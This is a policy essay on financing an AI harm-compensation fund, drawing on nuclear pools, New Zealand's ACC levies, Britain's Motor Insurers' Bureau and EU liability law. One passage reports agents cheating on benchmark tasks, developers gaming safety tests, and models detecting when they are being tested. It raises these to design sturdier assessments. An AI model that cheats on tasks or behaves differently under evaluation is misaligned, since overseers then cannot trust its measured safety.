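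Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Trout, who wrote the proposal, have a business interest in its success. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells safety standards and insurance for AI agents, and Trout works there. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses the job and states that the underlying research predated the job and received no money from the company. Still, an insurance requirement for AI developers could create customers for a firm like AIUC.

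The nuclear precedent also fits AI imperfectly, because AI developers compete directly. When utilities created INPO, most of them had regional monopolies and could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. But competitors do sometimes insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives the example of the largest US law firms, and argues that if AI developers shared liability for each other's accidents, as reactor owners do through Price-Anderson premiums, they would have a financial reason to monitor one another and might form a mutual insurer.

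With only two or three members, the mutual might be reluctant to punish any of them, and members could agree to keep standards low. A regulator should therefore be able to see the reviews and replace weak standards. The mutual would also not address most of the risk from H's chatbot, because deployers would not belong to it and ordinary medical errors are not catastrophes. It could instead give a broader fund an inspection score for A and B, to use alongside the fund's own assessments of H and C.

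### Safety factors in the invented fund

Suppose inspectors give each company in the invented fund a safety factor, lower for safer companies. The fund multiplies each company's risk-weighted exposure by that factor. The adjusted exposures add up to 48, so each unit costs $300 million ÷ 48 = $6.25 million.

| Party | Exposure | Safety factor | Adjusted exposure | Payment without factors | Payment with factors | Payment if H's factor becomes 1 |
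|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 12 | 0.75 | 9 | $90 million | $56.25 million | $61.4 million |
| Developer B | 14 | 1.5 | 21 | $105 million | $131.25 million | $143.2 million |
| Deployer H | 8 | 1.5 | 12 | $60 million | $75 million | $54.5 million |
| Deployer C | 6 | 1 | 6 | $45 million | $37.5 million | $40.9 million |

C pays less than before, even though its factor is 1, because the average factor, weighted by exposure, is 1.2. If H improves enough to earn a factor of 1, it saves about $20.5 million a year, so it has a financial reason to make improvements that cost up to that amount.

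The other three companies then pay $20.5 million more between them, because the fund still has to raise $300 million. They gain only if H's improvements cut that total by more than $25 million. Until then, they have a reason to dispute H's new score.

A fixed total also discourages companies from sharing what they learn. If H taught its methods to B, and B's factor also fell to 1, H's payment would rise from $54.5 million to $64.9 million. It would return to $54.5 million only if the fund's total bill fell by about $48 million.

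The fund could remove this problem by announcing a fixed price of $6.25 million per unit at the start of the year. H would then save $25 million by improving, the others would pay the same as before, and H could help B without raising its own payment. The fund would collect $275 million, so it would need a reserve in case claims did not fall by $25 million. Holmstrom's theorem implies that a fund can often give stronger incentives if its income does not have to match its costs exactly.

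### What the fund could measure for AI in 2026

Incident reports are one source of evidence. Yao notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but those reports would contain little about wrong dosages from H's chatbot. Charging by the number of reports would also penalise companies that look hard for problems. A better approach comes from US aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI fund could similarly charge nothing for a report and impose a heavy surcharge if a company conceals an incident.

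Assessors who work inside a developer can see more than outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

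These arrangements resemble the bank and nuclear inspections, but the developers chose the assessors and agreed to the terms voluntarily. If the assessors' findings determined a developer's contribution, the developer could give them less access or choose someone more lenient. The fund would need a legal right to appoint and pay the assessors, and to see what the developer had removed from the published version.

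Public tests are easier to compare. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results on how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. The rate was 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

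A fund should not turn these percentages directly into contributions. Cheating is a worrying sign in an agent that handles money or writes software, but a rate five times as high does not mean five times as many injuries. Google's two results also differ too widely for a single company-wide factor to reflect both. The fund could score each model separately and weight each score by how much customers use that model. Even then, a deployer's risk would depend partly on its own safeguards, which a test of the underlying model doesn't measure.

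Scores may also become less reliable once they affect payments. In the invented fund, B would save more than $47 million a year if its factor fell from 1.5 to 0.75. It could spend $10 million training its model on scenarios like those in the test, without making it safer anywhere else, and still save far more than it spent. Similarly, Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was undergoing a laboratory test and reduced its emissions only then. An AI model may also be able to detect when it is being tested.

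The choice of assessor affects this risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares independent verifiers, who lose nothing if their ratings are wrong, with the car insurers that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The insurers want accurate safety ratings because they pay for crashes. A statutory fund has less incentive than an insurer to rate accurately, because it can pass the cost of a bad rating on to its contributors. Since A, H and C all pay more if B's score is too good, they have a reason to check it and should be able to challenge it before an independent panel.

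The fund could make the tests harder to game by keeping the scenarios secret, changing them often and testing the same version of the model that customers use. It could also start with a narrow range of factors, perhaps 0.9 to 1.1, so that companies had less to gain from a misleading score. Each year it could compare the scores with its claims. If a factor of 1.5 is right, companies with that factor should cause about twice as much harm per unit of exposure as companies with a factor of 0.75. Four companies would be too few to test this, but several hundred deployers could be enough for a useful test within a few years. If the claims showed no such difference, the fund should narrow the range or stop using the score.

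## Deciding what users should pay

The patients and clinics that use Deployer H's chatbot can also prevent some harm, so the fund's designer has to decide whether to charge them as well as the companies. The answer differs for consumers, for businesses that use AI in their work, and for people who modify a model so much that they become developers.

**Consumers** are the most likely victims. They can heed warnings and check surprising answers, but they can also harm others by cloning a voice for a scam or passing a chatbot's diet plan to a sick friend. Charging them directly would be expensive because there are so many of them. Almost half of US adults had used a generative AI chatbot by June 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Raising a tenth of the hypothetical fund's $300 million from 100 million people would mean billing each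 person 30 cents, and each bill could easily cost more than that to collect.

**Businesses** that use AI are more likely than individual users to injure other people. A clinic can train its staff, have a nurse check doses and stop using a product that makes mistakes, and its patients suffer if it does none of these. Businesses already file tax returns, so a government could add the charge to an existing form. If 20,000 clinics paid $500 each and collection cost $50 per clinic, the fund would keep $9 million of the $10 million it raised.

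**People who substantially retrain a model** should pay as developers, because they control what the new version has learned and can test it before release. They may be hard to find. Lawmakers also have to define how much retraining counts as substantial. A threshold based on computing power alone would miss short, cheap retraining that removes a model's safeguards. Writing instructions for a model, as most business users do, should not count as retraining.

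### New Zealand's levies

New Zealand has the most complete system for charging the people who might be injured. Its Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) collects three main levies. The rates below, from ACC's *Levy results*, are for 2026/27, in New Zealand dollars before sales tax.

| Levy | Who pays | What it covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Employers and the self-employed | Injuries at work | Average of $0.69 per $100 of earnings |
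| Earners' | Workers | Injuries outside work, except on the roads | $1.52 per $100 of earnings, up to $156,641 |
| Motor vehicle | Vehicle owners | Injuries involving vehicles on public roads | Average of $131.94 per vehicle |

A worker who earns $70,000 pays $1,064, and an average employer pays another $483 for that worker. Taxpayers cover people without earnings. Each year's levies are meant to cover the lifetime cost of that year's injuries, so that later generations do not pay for them.

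The earners' levy doesn't depend on behaviour, so someone who climbs mountains every weekend pays the same rate as someone who stays at home. The work levy varies with risk, because ACC groups industries by their injury costs. Calculate.co.nz's *ACC Levy by Classification Unit Calculator NZ 2026/27*, an unofficial guide, lists work levy rates from roughly 10 cents to $8 or more per $100 of earnings.

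ACC compares the injury costs per vehicle for each vehicle class with those for petrol cars, according to its *Motorcycle levy changes*. If a class costs twice as much, its total levy is twice as high. ACC then subtracts what owners will probably pay through a levy on petrol, and charges the rest with the annual vehicle licence.

Motorcycles are an exception, because a levy that covered their full injury costs would be prohibitive. Riders paid about 28 per cent of those costs until July 2026 and now pay 33 per cent. Owners of other vehicles pay the rest. The annual levy on the largest petrol motorcycles rose from $428.19 to $624.93, not counting a separate $25 for safety programmes. ACC sets the rate by engine size. Larger engines are associated with higher claim costs but do not necessarily cause them.

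About 50 riders protested outside the Christchurch courts in June 2026, and a motorcyclists' group asked the High Court to review the ACC levy, which riders called "victim-blaming" (Otago Daily Times' *'Ridiculous': Motorcyclists challenge ACC levy*, 2026). Edmunds, a money correspondent, reported that other riders put their registrations on hold in protest. An AI fund that charged patients more because they were often injured could draw the same complaint, and its users could leave more easily than riders can, by switching to a foreign or unregistered service.

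### Rating schemes that New Zealand dropped

New Zealand has abandoned or begun closing three attempts to match levies more closely to risk.

From 2015 to 2019, ACC charged owners of safer cars less. The annual levy on a petrol car ranged from $18.00 in the safest band to $80.64 in the least safe. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Impact Summary* found no evidence that the scheme reduced injuries. The scheme cost about $500,000 a year to run. It also fell more heavily on poorer areas, where 35 per cent of cars had the lowest safety rating, compared with 24 per cent in the richest areas. Most people who commented wanted to keep the scheme, and some said it had influenced which car they bought. The ministry thought such choices mostly changed who owned the unsafe cars, without taking them off the road.

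ACC also gave small businesses a 10 per cent discount if they had no serious claims. MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) found little evidence that the discount changed behaviour. About 93 per cent of eligible businesses received it, and those that lost it were often just unlucky, since a small firm rarely has a serious accident. The discount ended in April 2026. Larger employers still get discounts of up to 50 per cent or surcharges of up to 100 per cent. The evidence that these reduce claims is also weak, and mostly limited to large firms in dangerous industries.

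The third scheme, Fleet Saver, gave trucking companies up to 40 per cent off if they passed a safety audit. Companies said the audits had improved their practices, but reviews in 2019 found no effect in ACC's claims data. According to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) on Fleet Saver, managers came to focus on passing the audit. Only 35 fleets remained by 2024. ACC closed the scheme to new entrants in 2025 and will end it in 2029.

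These schemes involved small sums, so they are weak evidence that larger incentives would fail. But a charge on AI users would probably be small too. If a difference of $62 a year did not get unsafe cars off the road, a few dollars a year is unlikely to make patients check their chatbot's answers.

### What users pay without a bill

Users can pay for a fund even if it never charges them, because companies recover part of their contributions through higher prices. How much they recover depends on supply and demand. H can pass on most of the cost if its customers have few alternatives or its competitors face the same charge. It must absorb more if patients can easily do without the chatbot, because more customers would leave if it raised its price. On the supply side, a company that can move its staff and computers into other work will shrink its health service rather than accept a much lower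 return, and the smaller supply keeps prices up.

With a risk weight of 2, H contributes $60 million. If it recovers 70 per cent of that through its prices, its customers bear $42 million, though the fund never bills them. On sales of $4 billion, this raises prices by about 1 per cent, or 21 cents on a $20 monthly subscription. The other $18 million comes mainly out of H's profits.

Suppose the law instead charged H's customers the $60 million in proportion to what they bought. They would buy less, and H would have to lower its prices to keep them. In a simple competitive market, the customers would again bear $42 million and H $18 million, but the fund would have to send out millions of bills. A direct charge is therefore worth its cost only if it changes how people use AI.

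In 1944 Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court defended pass-through in an opinion that Nguyen and colleagues quote. He argued that manufacturers could insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Many customers can each bear 21 cents a month more easily than one patient can bear a hospital bill.

Pass-through also leaves H with a reason to improve. H's poor safety factor costs it an extra $20.5 million. A safer competitor would not owe that, so H would lose customers if it added all of it to its prices.

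### Arguments for and against charging users directly

A charge on all users would make those who deliberately misuse AI contribute to the cost, but it would not deter them. A $3 charge will not stop a fraudster who hopes to steal $20,000 with a cloned voice, and millions of honest users would pay it too.

A better reason to charge businesses is to discourage careless reliance on AI. If a hospital group lets staff copy doses from a chatbot without checking them, a contribution that rises with its claims would give it a reason to stop. A single clinic, like New Zealand's small employers, would probably have too few claims for this to work.

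The best argument for some kind of user charge is that people who use a product more are generally exposed to more of its errors. New Zealand collects 6 cents on each litre of petrol, so people who drive more pay more, and even owners of unlicensed vehicles contribute. The levy paid with the licence is $56.75 for a petrol car and $115.34 for an electric car, according to ACC's *Paying levies if you own or drive a vehicle*. A petrol driver who uses less than about 980 litres a year therefore pays less in total than an electric driver.

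An AI fund could likewise add a usage charge to the bills deployers already send. But ACC does not put a levy on diesel, because boats and farm machinery use it too. Similarly, a charge on all AI use would fall on people who create little risk, so a charge per medical consultation would work better.

The main objection to charging users is that they cannot inspect the model. A patient doesn't know how often it gives wrong doses, and the developer may replace it overnight. Many people also use free services, and charging them would mean asking for their payment details. If the fund charged more for using less safe models, the extra charge might fall mainly on people who could not afford safer ones, as it did with New Zealand's car ratings.

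The designer should therefore let consumers contribute through prices. A direct charge could suit large businesses with high-risk uses if the government can collect it with an existing tax and the amount varies with their claims.

### Deductibles, reduced awards and recourse

A deductible can encourage users to take care without charging all of them in advance, because the fund leaves the first part of each loss unpaid. With a $500 deductible, a patient who loses $400 gets nothing and one who loses $40,000 gets $39,500. This saves the cost of handling small claims, but it reduces payments to careful patients as much as to careless ones.

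The fund could make the business that used the AI pay the deductible instead. New Zealand similarly makes employers pay the first week of compensation for an injury at work. MBIE calculated that this cost an employer $740.80 for a full-time worker on the minimum wage. A small manufacturer's no-claims discount was worth only $275 a year, so the first-week payment gave the employer a stronger reason to prevent the injury.

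Suppose each clinic owes the first $5,000 of any award to its patients, and one clinic's careless use of a chatbot leads to three awards a year. The clinic would save $15,000 by preventing them, so it would gain from a $10,000 programme of staff checks. Its patients would still receive their full awards. Patients should claim from the fund, which would then bill the clinic, so that the clinic cannot delay payment or talk them out of claiming.

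A reduced award targets carelessness more directly. Under the rule of comparative negligence, a patient who is 20 per cent at fault for a $40,000 loss receives $32,000. But the fund would have to investigate each patient's conduct, which brings back much of the cost of a lawsuit. H could also gain by covering its product with warnings and blaming patients who missed one. The fund can remove that advantage by counting the full $40,000 in H's claims record. It could also limit the reduction. Dutch courts generally award pedestrians and cyclists hit by motor vehicles at least half of their damages if they are 14 or older, and all of them if they are younger.

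For deliberate misuse, recourse is better than either alternative. The fund would pay the victim of a voice-cloning scam in full, then pursue the scammer for the money. It would often fail to find the scammer or recover anything, but honest users would not lose part of their awards because of someone else's crime.

### How mock jurors divide blame

A legislature could base users' contributions on how much blame they usually deserve. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment in which 199 Americans divided blame for harm involving generative AI. Each participant read two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

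The participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided it again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned some legal rules on compensation and saw how much money their percentages would amount to.

Among the 190 participants who passed the checks for both stories, 36 per cent blamed the AI system itself in at least one. When they had to move that blame, it often did not all go to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), some went to the victim, the user or both. Part of this was rescaling, as the other parties' shares grew in proportion to replace the AI's. But in 27 per cent of responses, the victim or user gained more than rescaling would explain.

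One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. After removing the AI, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. Under comparative negligence, a victim who lost $100,000 would then receive $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had taken on the AI's share.

The shift may be reasonable, because in two of the stories the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm. Some of the shift may also be ordinary inconsistency, because there was no comparison group that divided the blame twice without learning anything new.

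The legal rules made little difference on average, but small changes could greatly affect an award. One participant lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 per cent while giving essentially the same reasons. Under a rule that bars compensation for victims with at least half the fault, that change would raise the award for a $100,000 loss from nothing to $51,000.

People were better at ranking the parties than at assigning the percentages a fund would need. When a participant judged that one party had more obligation or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much blame in 84 per cent of comparisons. When a participant judged two parties to be alike in these respects, they assigned shares within 10 percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. People also separate blame from payment. In earlier research by Lima and colleagues,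 respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

Blame is also a poor guide to who can prevent the next accident. In the weight-loss story, participants put an average of 64 per cent of the fault on the victim. If a fund used that figure to divide the losses of 1,000 similar patients who lost $10,000 each, the deployer would bear at most $3.6 million of the $10 million total. It would therefore turn down a $5 million redesign that asked every customer about kidney disease before recommending a diet, even if this would have prevented all 1,000 injuries.

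## Covering harm by those who pay nothing: motor insurers' bureaux

An AI fund will sometimes compensate people for harm caused by someone who contributed nothing, such as a scammer with a cloned voice. The contributors have to pay these costs, which are the fund's uncovered share. Motor insurance has a similar problem, which European countries deal with through a motor insurers' bureau or guarantee fund that pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Insurers finance these bodies and can pass the cost on in premiums, so insured drivers end up paying it.

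A motor insurers' bureau is not necessarily a no-fault fund. In Britain, someone hit by an uninsured driver needs a valid legal claim against that driver, and the bureau pays roughly what an insurer would have paid. A no-fault fund could still charge its contributors the way a bureau does.

### The British levy

Any company that sells motor insurance in the United Kingdom must join the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) and pay its levy, according to MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. Greenwood, a government whip, told Parliament that the Road Traffic Act 1988 provides for the levy (*Motor Insurance*, 2026). MIB estimates its spending for the year and divides the total among its members. If a member goes bankrupt without paying, MIB can collect the debt from the others.

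Guidelines from MIB (2025) give the formula. MIB multiplies each insurer's premiums by a percentage that depends on the type of policy. The figure is 56 per cent for comprehensive car insurance, 95 per cent for car insurance with less cover and 64 per cent for commercial vehicles. These weights probably reflect how much of each premium pays for the liability cover that the law requires, since a comprehensive policy also covers the driver's own car. The insurer then pays:

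Levy = total to collect × (insurer's weighted premiums ÷ all insurers' weighted premiums)

In MIB's example, an insurer with about £8 million of premiums has £5.48 million of weighted premiums, or 0.045 per cent of the market. The total levy for 2025 was £530.3 million, so this insurer owed £238,450. At that rate, a £600 comprehensive policy added about £14.60 to an insurer's levy.

The FCA's *Motor Insurance Claims Analysis* (2025), a review by Britain's financial regulator, shows how the cost has changed.

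| Year | Cost of claims | Levy | Levy per insured vehicle | Share of average premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £329 million | £331 million | £9.64 | 2.2% |
| 2021 | £373 million | £394 million | £11.53 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | £388 million | £477 million | £13.80 | 3.2% |
| 2023 | £417 million | £532 million | £15.17 | 2.8% |
| 2024 | £452 million | £507 million | £13.60 | 2.2% |

MIB's *Business Plan 2026* sets the latest levy at £533.1 million, or about £14.40 per vehicle if the number of vehicles has not changed since 2024.

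In 2024 MIB settled the claims of more than 34,000 people. It received 8,206 new claims about uninsured drivers and 14,712 about hit-and-run drivers, some of whom had presumably bought insurance. The levy would therefore not disappear even if every driver had cover. MIB recovered £17.8 million that year from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts, less than 4 per cent of what it paid in claims.

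MIB saves little in advance. At the end of 2024 it expected to pay about £3 billion on existing claims but held only £236 million in investments and £60 million in cash. Future levies will supply most of the rest, so people who buy car insurance in 2030 will help pay for accidents that happened in 2024. Relying on future levies is fairly safe in a market where insurers collected £22 billion in premiums in 2024. An AI fund that relied on two large developers to pay old claims years later would take a much greater risk.

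### Germany's fund and EU law

EU law requires member states to make motor liability insurance compulsory and to maintain a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles. A 2021 directive also made compensation compulsory when a motor insurer becomes insolvent, according to a bill in the German Bundestag. A summary from the Austrian Parliament says the directive also gives more legal certainty about compensation for accidents involving vehicles that the law exempts from insurance.

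Germany's fund is an association of insurers called Verkehrsopferhilfe, or "help for traffic victims". Its rules appear in a notice from the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Bekanntmachung über den Entschädigungsfonds für Schäden aus Fahrzeugunfällen*, 2025). Insurers don't have to join the association, but they must contribute either way. Each insurer's share is proportional to its gross income from motor liability premiums in Germany two years earlier. The fund counts only liability premiums, so it doesn't need weights like MIB's.

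Both countries base contributions on premiums rather than the number of vehicles. An insurer charges more for a dangerous driver, so it also contributes more for that driver, and the fund never has to assess the risk itself. If the law required AI deployers to buy liability insurance, a fund could charge their insurers in the same way. Deployer H would then contribute more than Deployer C for each dollar of sales if insurers considered medical advice riskier than customer service. However, contributions would reflect risk only as accurately as premiums do, and insurers have few AI claims on which to base premiums.

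The German rules also cover insurers that leave the market or fail. An insurer that stops selling motor cover still owes its share of the cost of accidents that happened while it was in business. The association keeps a reserve of up to €1 million for insolvencies and collects the rest as needed. It can start collecting when supervisors warn that an insurer is in trouble, and it can require insurers to provide security that would survive their bankruptcy. An AI fund could use similar powers against a start-up that might close before its victims claim.

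German law makes it hard for drivers to argue that they could not get insurance. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter* (1965), the country's compulsory insurance act, requires insurers to accept almost every applicant, though they can charge more for a demonstrably higher risk. The act exempts the federal government, the states and cities of more than 100,000 people from buying insurance, but requires them to compensate victims as an insurer would, up to the legal minimum cover. A large AI developer could have a similar choice between paying into a fund and proving that it can compensate its own victims.

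### What insurers gain from reducing uninsured driving

Insurers as a group benefit when fewer people drive uninsured, because the levy falls. MIB's *2025 Business Plan* gives this as a reason for making prevention central to its work. But the levy formula does not reward an insurer's own prevention efforts, so each insurer saves only its share of any reduction.

Aviva, which bought Direct Line in July 2025, gains more than most insurers when MIB's costs fall. The two companies had 10.5 and 10.8 per cent of the car insurance market, according to Honest John's *The Latest UK Car Insurance Costs & Statistics*. If the combined company pays about 21 per cent of the levy and spends £1 million on a campaign that cuts MIB's costs by £3 million, it saves about £640,000 in levy but still loses about £360,000 overall. The small insurer in MIB's example would save only £1,350 from the same campaign.

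The FCA notes that individual insurers pay some claims directly instead of through MIB, which can happen when a driver's policy turns out to be invalid. This gives an insurer a reason to check its own customers' details, but not to look for drivers who never bought a policy.

MIB reduces the free-rider problem by spending its members' money on prevention. It plans to spend £21 million in 2026 on its programme to end uninsured driving, including £11 million from reserves. The programme would pay for itself if it cut the expected £456 million of claims by about 4.6 per cent.

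MIB also runs the national database of insurance policies, which police use to check vehicles. It is useful only if insurers send accurate records promptly. MIB plans to give each insurer a report comparing its data with agreed standards, according to an update on MIB's *Accelerating to Zero* strategy. A levy surcharge for late or inaccurate records would give insurers a stronger reason to improve them. An AI fund could impose a similar surcharge on hosts that kept poor records of who used their computers.

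### Evidence on enforcement and prices

Claims involving uninsured drivers in Britain fell from 25,000 in 2004 to about 9,000 a year, though MIB says progress has since stalled. Police have seized more than 2.5 million uninsured vehicles since 2005. Enforcement probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much without comparing Britain with similar places that enforced less. The decline was also uneven, with an older Insurance Post article, *Uninsured driver claims rise for first time in over a decade*, reporting a rise of almost 10 per cent in one year.

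The strongest evidence concerns how well police can find uninsured vehicles. In 2024 MIB paid for officers in six police forces to concentrate on uninsured driving in particular areas. They stopped 2,636 vehicles and seized 1,058, or 40 per cent. About 335,000 uninsured vehicles are on British roads on any day, according to MIB's *Accelerating to Zero*, equivalent to 0.9 per cent of the 37 million vehicles in the FCA's figures. Stopping the same number of vehicles at random would have found only about 25 uninsured ones. However, this doesn't prove that fewer people drive uninsured as a result.

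Letters reach many more people. MIB's two letter schemes sent 961,844 letters to suspected uninsured drivers in 2024, and 627,053 people then corrected their insurance status. Some of them would have noticed a lapsed policy anyway, and MIB does not report what happened to similar drivers who received no letter.

The number of uninsured vehicles seized is a poor measure of the uninsured rate, because it also depends on police effort. British seizures rose from 132,435 to 158,594 over five years, according to GB News' *Uninsured driving cases surge as police seize thousands of vehicles*. Ireland introduced a database in 2024 that lets police check insurance by scanning number plates. Police there seized about 18,900 uninsured vehicles in the first year and more than 19,600 in the second, based on figures in The Irish Times' *Nearly 20,000 uninsured vehicles seized by gardaí in 2025, new figures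 show* (2026). The uninsured rate in either country could have risen or fallen while seizures increased.

MIB considers the price of insurance one of the main reasons people drive without it, according to CILT's *Record number of uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026). If so, a higher levy could raise premiums and lead more people to drive uninsured, which would raise the levy again, but the levy is too small a part of the premium to have much influence. Recent British figures also show no clear link between premiums and uninsured driving. Average premiums at the insurers the FCA studied rose from £427 in 2022 to £545 in 2023 and £619 in the first half of 2024, yet new claims about uninsured drivers rose only 1 per cent in 2024. Premiums fell by 9 per cent in 2025, according to the Association of British Insurers, but seizures of uninsured cars that year were the highest in 17 years. National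 averages could still hide a strong effect on young drivers, who often face much higher prices.

Some people are uninsured by mistake. MIB's *New research shows young drivers most likely to be accidentally uninsured* found that a quarter of drivers aged 18 to 24 did not know that insurance was compulsory. A reminder would do more for people uninsured by mistake than a lower price or a higher fine.

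The £300 fine for driving uninsured is low compared with the average premium, which the ABI reports was £564 in 2025. A driver who deliberately went uninsured and was fined once a year would still save £264, although police could also seize the car. MIB wants a fine of £1,200. Counting only the fine, going uninsured would then cost more on average than buying an average-priced policy if the yearly chance of being fined exceeded 47 per cent.

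An AI fund can use the same calculation to set its penalties. If a deployer owes $50,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, it must have to pay more than $250,000 when caught, or it can expect to save money by not contributing. Better detection allows a lower penalty, so if the chance of being caught were 80 per cent, any amount above $62,500 would be enough.

Bringing more people into a scheme also doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. Cohen and Dehejia's results suggest that newly insured drivers may take less care. Collecting from non-payers makes a fund fairer, but the fund still needs to reward safety.

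### How large an uncovered share contributors can bear

British drivers can afford MIB's levy because it adds only about 2 per cent to their premiums. Counting non-payers can understate the cost they impose, because MIB says uninsured drivers are more likely to speed, drink and drive, and be involved in fatal collisions.

If non-payers cause a fraction u of a fund's costs, contributors pay 1 ÷ (1 − u) times the cost of the harm they cause themselves, so the extra charge grows faster than u. The table divides the invented fund's $300 million bill using a risk weight of 2.

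| Uncovered share | Harm by non-payers | Extra charge on contributors' own costs | Developer A's part | Developer B's part | Deployer H's part | Deployer C's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 million | 2% | $1.8 million | $2.1 million | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |
| 10% | $30 million | 11% | $9 million | $10.5 million | $6 million | $4.5 million |
| 30% | $90 million | 43% | $27 million | $31.5 million | $18 million | $13.5 million |
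| 50% | $150 million | 100% | $45 million | $52.5 million | $30 million | $22.5 million |

If non-contributors cause 2 per cent of the harm, the contributing companies would probably accept the extra charge as a cost of running the scheme. If non-contributors cause 50 per cent, each contributor pays as much for outsiders as for the harm its own group causes, and its products have to compete with those of companies that pay nothing. A large uncovered share can also grow, because higher charges give contributors a reason to leave. Suppose 100 companies each cause $3 million of harm. If ten stop contributing, the other 90 pay $3.33 million each. If that persuades another 30 to leave, the remaining 60 pay $5 million each.

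Nobody has measured what share of AI harm is caused by those who would pay nothing into a fund. It could be small in a fund for commercial health chatbots, but much larger in one that also covered fraud or open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Large AI companies would have more reason than most insurers to pursue non-payers. Developer A pays 30 per cent of the bill for harm by non-payers, so it saves 30 cents for each dollar of that harm it helps to prevent. It might, for example, report an unregistered deployer that was using its model.

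### Whether AI has the other safeguards

Few vehicles are uninsured, partly because the law requires every vehicle to have cover. AI companies have no equivalent general duty, but a legislature could create one and require companies to prove they have contributed when they seek permissions or services they already need. MIB plans to test a similar approach by letting councils check a taxi's insurance before they license it. It is also exploring checks by parking and roadside assistance companies. App stores, hosting companies and payment companies could similarly refuse to serve a health chatbot whose provider had not paid into the fund. These checks would miss anyone who uses none of those services.

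A fund can also deny its benefits to those who don't contribute. The British government plans to stop uninsured drivers from claiming compensation for damage to their own property. An AI fund that protects companies from lawsuits could protect only contributors, so a deployer that failed to pay could still be sued for full damages.

Number plates let police connect most vehicles to an owner and a policy. Account records and logs can do the same for AI products that run on a company's servers, and a patient who uses H's chatbot at least knows its name. But someone who receives a call from a cloned voice cannot tell which model produced it. That victim resembles someone injured by a hit-and-run driver, and hit-and-runs make up nearly two-thirds of MIB's new claims.

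E-scooters show how a new technology can fall outside a system built around registration. Privately owned ones have no number plates, and the FCA estimates that uninsured riders of e-scooters, e-bikes and similar vehicles cause about £50 million of injury costs a year. MIB wants a new legal category for e-scooters that meet certain rules, which would not need insurance. That would make many riders lawful, but someone would still have to pay the people they injured. An AI law that exempted small or experimental products would also need to specify who pays the people those products harm.

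The motor levy could itself end up covering AI harm caused by self-driving cars. MIB is working with the government so that it can compensate victims of uninsured self-driving cars. It also wants the right to recover the money from the manufacturer if the vehicle was at fault, as insurers already can under Britain's law on automated vehicles. Without that right, ordinary motorists would pay for harm caused by a manufacturer's faulty software.

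Recovering compensation from the person responsible raises little money in motor insurance. Without the £17.8 million that MIB recovered in 2024, its levy would have needed to be only about 3.5 per cent higher. An AI fund might recover more from solvent companies than MIB can from uninsured drivers, but it should set its contributions without counting on this income.

Recovering money from foreign companies may require funds to cooperate. When a motor insurer licensed in another country becomes insolvent, the German fund can pay the victim and seek repayment from that country's fund. AI funds could make similar agreements, so that a patient injured by a foreign chatbot could claim at home and the fund in the deployer's country would reimburse the home fund. Both countries would need a fund, and the deployer's country would have to charge its own companies for harm they caused abroad.

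## When open-weight developers stay outside the fund

A developer could legally stay outside an AI fund by giving its model away, unlike a driver, who breaks the law by going uninsured. If the fund charges a percentage of revenue, a developer with no sales owes nothing.

A developer that gives its model away may still profit if it sells advertising, cloud computing or chips, because a popular model can increase those sales. The fund could try to charge this income, but it would have to estimate how much of it came from the free model, and the developer would argue for a low figure.

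Foreign developers are even harder to charge. A fund in the Southeast Asian country where Tran's chatbot operates could bill the model's American developer, but it could not easily enforce payment if the developer had no office, assets or customers there.

A charge based on use would not solve the problem, because the developer doesn't know how many copies exist or how many tokens they process. Others can retrain a copy and publish it under a new name, so investigators may be unable to trace an injury to the original model. The developer cannot recall a faulty version either.

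### What EU law exempts

Legislators have also given open-source software special treatment. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The victim must still prove the defect and its link to the injury, but courts can presume either one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

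The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, this exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation. Posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial supply, but charging for it does, and so does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

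A free product can also be commercial, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service may be liable, though no court has yet decided such a case under the new rules. The table applies the directive to a defective model.

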